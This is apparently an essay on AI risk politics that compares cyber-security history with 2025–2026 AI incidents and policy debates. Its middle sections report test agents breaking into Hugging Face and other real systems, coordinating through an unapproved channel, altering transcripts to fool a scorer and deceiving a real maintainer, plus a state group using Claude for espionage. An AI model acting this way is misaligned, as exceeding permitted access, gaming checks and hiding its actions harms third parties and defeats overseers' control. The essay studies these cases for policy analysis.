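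The record may still bear on how far to trust people who announce unprecedented dangers. If officials and experts have exaggerated one threat, a listener can reasonably demand better evidence for the next. But this is only a reason to examine the evidence, and it applies less to people who took no part in the earlier warnings. The argument from a once-only catastrophe does not favour the warnings either, because it could be used to defend any prediction of doom, however absurd, against the objection that nothing has happened yet. A serious case for extinction risk therefore has to rest on evidence about AI systems and about whether people could keep control of them.

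## Human attackers and misaligned systems as sources of threat

The people who warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor mostly had human enemies in mind. Hansen and Nissenbaum take a typical list from Hundley and Anderson: hackers, criminals, terrorists, commercial organizations, and nations seeking political or military gain. A government can try to identify, deter, prosecute or negotiate with such attackers. Misalignment seems to leave it with nobody to treat this way, because the danger comes from a system that a company built and runs itself. If so, much of what states learned from cyber security will not help.

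Human attackers and misaligned systems are different sources of threat, but this is not the same as the difference between cyber and AI, because computer security has always dealt with accidents as well as enemies, and AI risk also involves human attackers. The difference between attackers and misaligned systems also affects some security tools much more than others.

### What each security tool assumes

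Attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack, assumes that the culprit is someone other than the victim and has reasons to hide. During the attacks on Estonia, officials said they had traced some traffic to addresses in the Russian president's administration, and Russian officials replied that hackers could have used those addresses to spoil relations between the two countries. Attribution matters mainly because the other tools can only be used against a named culprit. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. None of them has stood trial, but the next year Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies for commercial gain, and security firms observed fewer Chinese intrusions for a while.

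Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by threatening to punish them. Suppose a successful attack is worth *b* to the attacker, who sees a probability *p* of getting caught and would then face a penalty *c*. The threat works if *p* × *c* is greater than *b*. An attacker who stands to gain 10 and sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught will hold back only if the penalty exceeds 100. Better attribution raises *p* and heavier punishment raises *c*, but the attacker must also know about the threat, have something to lose and act on the calculation. Deterrence by denial instead makes success so unlikely that an attack isn't worth the effort. It can work on an attacker that doesn't fear punishment, as long as the attacker tends to give up on hopeless projects.

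Imprisoning a hacker warns others and keeps the hacker away from computers for a time, but only the warning depends on fear. Similarly, shutting down or retraining a misaligned model can prevent a repetition even if the threat of this doesn't influence other models. Unlike a hacker, though, a model can have many copies, and the developer has to reach all of them.

Perimeter defence is designed to keep intruders out of a network, but a misaligned system starts inside, with whatever accounts and permissions its developers gave it. Security engineers faced this problem with dishonest employees long before AI. They learned to give each user only the access the job requires, to separate the parts of a network and to keep records that users cannot alter. These measures do not depend on knowing what the insider wants, so they should also work against a misaligned system, unless it is much better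 at finding gaps than the engineers are at closing them.

Threats, trials and treaties make attackers less willing to attack, while barriers and restricted access give them fewer opportunities. Misalignment mainly undermines the first group of tools. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) avoids the security term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. For deliberate harm, he lists countermeasures such as checks on customers, disruption of malicious users and stronger security around models. For unintended harm, he lists accountability and analysis of why a system failed.

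### Computer accidents and the Morris worm

Hundley and Anderson's "cyberspace safety" referred to dangers that involve no enemy. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention a breakdown at the Danish Medicines Agency in June 2007 that left 20,000 Danes without their medication. The breakdown may have done more direct harm to ordinary people than the attacks on Estonia a few weeks earlier, but there was no attacker for an alliance to organize against.

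Accidents of this kind still differ from misalignment. A broken server stops doing its job, whereas a misaligned system may competently do something nobody wanted. Chin draws this distinction between harm from a model's failures and harm from its capabilities. Unlike a crashed server, a misaligned system may also look for ways around the engineers trying to repair it.

The Morris worm is a closer parallel to a misaligned system than a deliberate attack is, because it caused damage that its author apparently did not intend. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it in November 1988. According to the appeal court that later heard his case, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the program to take up little of each computer's time. He underestimated how often it would copy itself onto machines it had already reached, and computers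 across the country slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that it affected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

Morris's program spread in a way he had not intended and could not stop, but he had released it deliberately, so the courts had somebody to punish. In 1991 the appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization, not that he meant to damage them. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

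The American government also responded without needing to identify a culprit. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect incident reports and coordinate repairs. Such a team can work before anyone knows whether a spy, a student or a mistake caused the incident. Cyber security therefore offers a precedent for handling misalignment, although the public warnings of the 1990s drew on a different part of its history.

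### The 2025 espionage campaign

AI risk also comes from conventional human attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The operators had given Claude a false account of what the work was for.

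Anthropic closed the group's accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check. Disputes like this about attribution are familiar. The campaign's sponsor had aims and could in principle lose something by pursuing them, so what governments know about deterring state hackers applies here.

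Automating most of the work does not change this, but it makes espionage cheaper, which raises the net value of an attack and therefore the threat needed to deter one. The model also sometimes hindered its operators by reporting that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work. Such unreliability also inconveniences honest customers, and developers are trying to remove it, which would help spies too.

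### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks with software tools, had acted against real systems during tests. The first was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know whose system it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

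OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions carry, and they were supposed to have no internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they reached Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

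The agents were also supposed to work separately. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

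OpenAI and METR give slightly different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and they were right, so searching for legitimate solutions would have made little sense. METR's account of the attack itself is better supported because it quotes extensively from the agents' written reasoning, though OpenAI's may well describe why they first became interested in Hugging Face. In both accounts, the agents' goal was a passing score, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product.

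It is less clear that the agents were unaware of what they were doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee's remark fits the later evidence, but Fortune's claim does not. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives a model, but it does rule out the simplest explanation, that the agents had no way to tell the attack from the test.

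METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says that version mentions every important omission. The researchers could not question the main model, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training. OpenAI did, and concluded that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this became more common as training went on.

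The second disclosure came from Anthropic on 30 July. News of OpenAI's incident had prompted it to review its own cyber tests, and within a day it found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. PBS News reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that their instructions described a fictional scenario. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse, but the models had been through their normal safety training. These cases look more like accidents than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the people who set up the tests had told the models to attack a fictional network but left a real one within reach.

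AISI reported the third set of incidents on 4 August. A second independent tester disclosed others the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a cyber security evaluation, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

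Scientific American pointed out that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code. He refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. AISI still considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real.

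The incidents involved different degrees of awareness. OpenAI's agents recognised that they were out of bounds, Anthropic's models mistook a real network for a simulated one, and AISI could not tell which was true in its case. A prosecutor would treat people in these positions very differently. The difference also affects how to prevent another incident. Clearer instructions and better isolation might have been enough in Anthropic's case, but models that recognise a limit and cross it also need different training.

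### Who could be deterred

The table compares four cases. They don't divide neatly into cyber attacks with enemies and AI incidents without them.

| Case | Intent | Operator | Who could be deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Deliberate disruption, for political reasons | Many participants, mostly unidentified; no accepted link to the Russian state | Participants, if the authorities could find them; a state, if they could prove its role |
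| Morris worm, 1988 | Deliberate entry, unintended damage | One graduate student | Morris and others tempted to try the same |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Deliberate spying | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic, using Claude | The group and its sponsor |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No human intended the intrusion; the agents wanted a passing score | OpenAI | OpenAI, but probably not the agents |

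Attribution worked best in the Hugging Face case, which had no human enemy. Almost nobody was held responsible for the attacks on Estonia, where a court fined one student. OpenAI found suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. Companies keep detailed records of what their models do, while spy agencies do not usually admit to attacks. But Hugging Face had already published its account by then, and The Record thought it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack otherwise. If a company had missed the activity or chosen not to disclose it, the victim could have been left looking for a foreign hacker.

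The records may not always be this good. METR found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The alterations it saw were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, with no sign that the agents wanted to mislead people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records. False evidence from a human attacker mainly obscures who was responsible. Here, the operator's identity was never in doubt once OpenAI looked, and the danger is that engineers will misunderstand why the system acted as it did and fix the wrong thing.

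Deterring the agents themselves is a different matter, because the prospect of a penalty made them hide what they were doing. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them if they had obtained an answer improperly. METR describes them warning one another not to look at such answers and searching for ways to change the record. In the earlier inequality, *c* was close to zero, because an agent with an impossible task was going to fail anyway. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the others might learn something from them. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, and as far as METR could establish,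 the scorer they feared did not exist.

Instructions had more effect than penalties. In a test that OpenAI devised after the incident, models were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The result is preliminary and favors OpenAI's own product. Still, it suggests that developers can reduce the threat by changing a model's instructions, an option that network defenders don't have with human spies.

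The inequality also applies to the company operating the models, if *b* is the time and money it saves by containing them less carefully. OpenAI had chances to be more careful. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down and restarted cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to notice or act on several warnings. A company that expected heavy losses from an escape might well have stopped the test in June.

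The law used to convict Morris would probably not provide that expectation, because nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Negligence rules might, and they resemble the way governments treat chemical plants, which fits the risk-based framing described earlier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. His statement addresses intent, which a criminal court would consider, but leaves open whether OpenAI took enough care.

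Heavier penalties for operators could improve containment but also reduce disclosure, unless the law required companies to report incidents. Outsiders know much of what they do about this incident because OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's researchers write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about how to word and edit their findings. Publicity alone may not be much of a penalty. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that such disclosures also advertise how capable a company's models are, and advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR has since corroborated the main events.

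Deterring operators also becomes less effective as they lose control of their systems. OpenAI could end the July incident because the agents ran on machines it controlled. If a more capable system copied itself to computers whose owners did not know it was there, fining the developer would punish the mistake without stopping the system. Pressure on operators therefore has to work before a system escapes their control.

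Deterrence also matters for the inflation lesson. Gartzke attributed the absence of a great cyber attack partly to states' fear of military retaliation. Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that this fear would restrain a misaligned agent. Retaliation could also add to the danger. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it for about a week, and a government that suffered a similar attack on its power grid during a crisis might have blamed a rival. That scenario is speculative, but the restraint of states since 1993 is still poor evidence about systems that no state directs.

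### Whether a security framing looks for a human enemy

Hugging Face's first announcement referred throughout to an "attacker". The company knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but supposed that somebody had either removed the restrictions on a commercial model or used an unrestricted one. This guess was sensible, since almost every previous intrusion had a person behind it, but it was wrong. It came directly from the ordinary vocabulary of computer security.

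OpenAI, which operated the agents, describes them in terms of both kinds of threat. In the security section of its report, it compares them with "traditional threat actors" and warns that real attackers will copy them. In the alignment section, it examines flawed tasks and the rewards it gave in training. Both descriptions are useful, but they lead to different work. Anyone who read only the security section would conclude that other organizations need stronger defences, and might miss that OpenAI's training had encouraged the behaviour. Chin's scheme, from the year before, has a similar difficulty. He classes cyber offence as deliberate and the work of a single agent, whereas the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and no human intention.

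The history of cyber security gives some reason to expect public warnings to favor human enemies. Its public warnings were about the enemies on Hundley and Anderson's list, while "cyberspace safety" remained a specialist term. An enemy makes a better story, and military and police bodies already know what to do about one. Accidents also tend to embarrass the organizations that would have to announce them.

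Two name changes in 2025 suggest that AI policy also tends to focus on human attackers. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a team to study criminal misuse. Ministers said the name reflected a focus on serious risks. Their examples, all of which involve human offenders, were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to assess "adversary" AI systems for hidden access and foreign influence, along with cyber, biological and chemical risks.

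The British institute's later work counts against the suspicion. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It has also continued to test models for abilities that could help them escape human control, such as copying themselves to other machines. The government had said that the renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so it dropped social harms rather than misalignment. When its own agents misbehaved in July 2026, AISI declared a security incident even without a human culprit, contained it within about an hour of discovery and published what the models had done.

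The American evidence is harder to interpret. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a rejection of censorship and regulation. The instructions to examine adversaries' systems do fit the usual pattern of national securitization, in which a rival state is the enemy. But an administration that simply disliked regulation might have dropped "safety" anyway.

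## The technical community as the source of the alarm

In the 1990s, politicians, officials and journalists did most of the talking about an electronic Pearl Harbor. The best-known warnings about AI have come from the researchers and executives who develop it, and in September 2026 the American president told them they were wrong. The securitization of cyber security and that of AI therefore seem to have had different leaders, defence officials in the first case and developers in the second. If so, the expertise lesson needs reconsidering, because the computer scientists of the 1990s lent their authority to officials who were willing to act on it.

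### Who warned first about computers

The contrast is false as a claim about who spoke first. *Computers at Risk*, written by computer scientists, appeared five years before President Clinton set up his commission. In May 1998, seven members of the L0pht, a group of hackers from Boston, told a Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable within half an hour. American officials also spoke early about AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission published an interim report in November 2019, three and a half years before leading developers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

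Scientists and officials were among the securitizing actors for both cyber security and AI, but the scientists gave different warnings. *Computers at Risk* came from the profession that had built the networks. It located the danger in intruders and careless design, and called for sturdier systems, which meant more work for computer scientists. It did not ask the industry to make computers more slowly. AI developers warn that their product may itself do the harm, and they have asked governments to limit what they may do. Many of them say that humanity is in danger, whereas the warnings of the 1990s mostly concerned the United States.

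In the 1970s, biologists observed a moratorium that limited their own experiments. Cyber security has no real counterpart to this, so its history is a poor guide to what happens when a profession asks for restraint.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how scientists and officials speak about AI. They sorted passages from their twenty-five texts under thirty codes, such as "risk", "militarization" and "adversary", taking most of the codes from securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. The counts fit their division between threat and risk fairly well. Passages about an adversary overlapped with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. Passages about catastrophe overlapped with control 41 times, with regulation 19 times and never with militarization.

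Their clearest comparison is between President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and the National Security Commission's report, which they cite as the interim report of 2019. "Militarization" made up 1.60 per cent of codings in Biden's order and 10.67 per cent in the Commission's report, while "regulation" made up 20.32 and 3.34 per cent respectively. They also counted 696 references to China in the Commission's report.

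Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the gap may reflect the two bodies' different jobs, since Congress had asked the Commission to think about national security in particular. They also considered party politics, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term, but left the question open because an order Trump signed in December 2020 reads more like Biden's. The two documents are also four years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between, which could account for some of the difference.

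Most of the texts from technical organizations presented AI as a threat to all of humanity (macrosecuritization) and called for countries to act together. The exceptions included an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who saw China as the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect scientists and politicians to compete for the authority to define the danger, partly because scientists tend to speak for humanity and governments for the nation.

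A corpus of this size can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. The study included government documents only if they explicitly discussed AI in connection with security, risk or emerging threats, so it provides little evidence of how often officials discuss AI in other terms. Three of the technical texts come from a single series of meetings. The technical group also includes Project 2025, which fits poorly with the work of scientists because it is a political programme by conservative think tanks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't report checking whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and has an interest in the subject.

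Their texts also stop in 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in 2025, so their main example of risk-based framing is no longer American policy. The developers have since become much more specific about what they want.

### From one sentence to speed limits

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. It calls for making it a "global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and its signers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based because it concerns survival and compares AI with nuclear war. That classification is doubtful under their own scheme, in which threat-based framing is supposed to justify exceptional measures. The signers asked for no particular measure, and a government could have satisfied them by funding more research.

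The International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between researchers from China and the West, produced longer statements in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but thought that research and international governance could reduce most of the danger. This is risk-based language, even though the feared outcome is just as bad.

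In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. They were not asking for a slowdown now.

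It also had more support from company leaders than the word "employees" suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. The signers said that no company could realistically slow down by itself.

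By September, Amodei thought it was time for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal to pause AI because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thought researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

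Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

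In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would turn some of this into law. The legislation would include speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI.

Most of these requests are for ordinary regulation. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The agreement between companies comes closest to an exceptional measure, because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", but he wants the government to permit them openly.

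He speaks for the United States as well as for humanity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips from China and to prevent Beijing from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. In his second essay he opposes a complete pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mostly found national securitization and macrosecuritization in different texts, but he uses both in the same one. This may help to persuade the American government, but it gives the Chinese government a reason to doubt that the safety measures are meant for everybody.

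### The president's answer

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. On a visit to Ireland, he said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) counted this as his third attack on AI safety regulation in three days.

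Trump responded with a different threat, a Chinese victory, and accused his critics of disloyalty, rather than returning AI to ordinary politics, as a politician who thought the danger exaggerated might have. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the same argument more politely, saying that a rushed attempt to regulate AI would lose the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". In the theory's terms, both men answered a macrosecuritization with a national securitization, as Buzan and Wæver would expect.

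David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, had another objection. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. Sacks also had reason to worry about where the alarm might lead, because executives who call their product a danger to everyone make it easier for others to argue that the state should own it. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had warned in June against nationalizing AI companies.

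The White House later partly relented. Before the end of September it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and had drawn up a safety accord with leading AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December at which officials set dates for the companies to hire external auditors and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. The accord is voluntary, so Trump could accept it without giving up his objection to regulation. Gold (2026) had observed just beforehand, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, that Trump's position contrasted even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

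Voters and legislators are also part of the audience. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. His organization, 80,000 Hours, campaigns on AI risk, but he acknowledges that a presidential veto would be hard to override. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

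These voters may not have accepted that humanity's survival is at stake. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) mentions opposition to data centres near people's homes and worries about jobs and children's education. Legislators can respond to these familiar political complaints without declaring an emergency.

### Whether developers profit from the warnings

Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as a reason to disbelieve them, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. It could just as well be a reason to believe them, since people rarely invent claims that would ruin their own business. But this holds only if the warnings are bad for business, which several critics deny.

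*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harm. Cigarette manufacturers met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by demanding more research. The nuclear industry also played down its dangers. AI executives instead emphasized the dangers of their technology in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were concerned with discrimination and deepfakes. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

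Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings were convenient, but he has to infer the motive from their timing. Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he founded a company that laws could restrict. University researchers with no product to protect have given similar warnings. Kayser-Bril's theory also fits 2023 better than 2026, because a company that wanted to distract people from present harm would be unlikely to draw attention to break-ins that its own models had just carried out.

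*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) makes a simpler objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out newer rivals. Amodei gives the objection some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since a limit on all companies may do the leader very little harm.

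Sacks also accused the companies of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. They may well fear such lawsuits, but a company has reason to do so only if it thinks its models could contribute to an attack. Such fear would therefore be some evidence for the warning.

The same companies have used security arguments against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would decide the outcome of a global competition. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view behind such appeals that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that this makes sense only if a technical lead lasts, regulation slows companies down, and the extra speed improves security more than losing the rules harms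 it. His main evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That gap may have grown since. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September 2026 that China was too far behind to threaten the West's lead even if American companies slowed down.

By then Altman was saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He may have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face, which would be reasonable. Still, someone who heard OpenAI appeal to rivalry with China one year and to caution the next has good reason to look at the company's actions as well as its statements.

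An action is better evidence of a company's sincerity when the company gives something up and acts alone. Suppose a listener thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not. If nine in ten sincere companies would ask for a limit on the whole industry, but so would six in ten market leaders that only wanted to protect their position, the request raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to only 60 per cent. If half the sincere companies would make some sacrifice alone, but only one in ten of the others would, that sacrifice raises it from 50 to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the letter and most of Amodei's plan are requests for a limit on the whole industry, which is the weaker kind of evidence.

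Some of the companies' actions come closer to real sacrifices. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, though companies put off share offerings for many reasons. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access before any law required it, and Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, only partly agrees. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that its attempt to lead the field pushes other companies to race.

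The warnings therefore hurt the developers' interests in some ways and serve them in others, but neither effect determines whether the warnings are true. The best evidence about the attack on Hugging Face is the record of what the agents did, which METR's researchers examined. That record would be the same whatever Altman or Amodei stood to gain.

### What disagreement among experts changes

Expert authority did not shield AI from political dispute in 2026, contrary to what the expertise lesson predicts. The president dismissed the country's leading developers, and AI became an issue in a national election.

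Experts also contradict one another in public. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, while LeCun has long dismissed such fears. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, considers the risks overblown. Even the companies that agree about pacing disagree about other dangers. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter praising open development that summer, and warned that models could help with cyber or biological attacks.

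Disagreement among experts should weaken technification, because a listener can't defer to experts who contradict each other. Hansen and Nissenbaum saw this happen in environmental politics. But disagreement also lets politicians choose the expert who suits them. Trump called the warnings a hoax while speaking by telephone to Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang's company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so his reassurance is no more disinterested than Amodei's alarm.

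Public argument about whether AI is dangerous can also leave the details to experts. Sacks wrote to Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and concluded that the companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down. He was sceptical of their motives, but he left them as much authority as if he had deferred to them. Cyber security experts gained influence because officials believed them, whereas AI developers can keep control of the important decisions without being believed, as long as nobody else can inspect the models.

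Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr separated the question of how large a risk is, which experts can try to measure, from the question of how much risk people should accept, which involves public values. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. But he thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with the measurement. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations now answer both questions, and use talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify lower safety standards, especially in military systems.

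Their complaint about motives fits the arms race better than existential risk. In 2026 the people who warned most loudly about catastrophe were asking for slower development and more outside scrutiny. Their point about authority is stronger because it applies even to sincere developers, who have no special right to decide what chance of disaster the public should bear.

Amodei's first step would leave that decision with the companies. The evaluators would do valuable work by checking whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, but the company would still choose them. He does say that society must have a voice in how people use AI, and legislation of the kind he outlined in November could give Congress that role. Under the White House accord, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027, and a committee of its own board will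 review whether it complies. Congress has not yet decided how much risk those standards may allow.

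## Private ownership of networks and of frontier models

Private ownership by itself does not distinguish AI from cyber security. Private companies build and own the leading AI models, and companies also owned most of the networks, even though people tend to associate cyber security with armies and spy agencies. The Bush administration accepted private ownership of the networks in the 2003 National Strategy and called the private sector "best equipped and structured to respond" to a changing threat.

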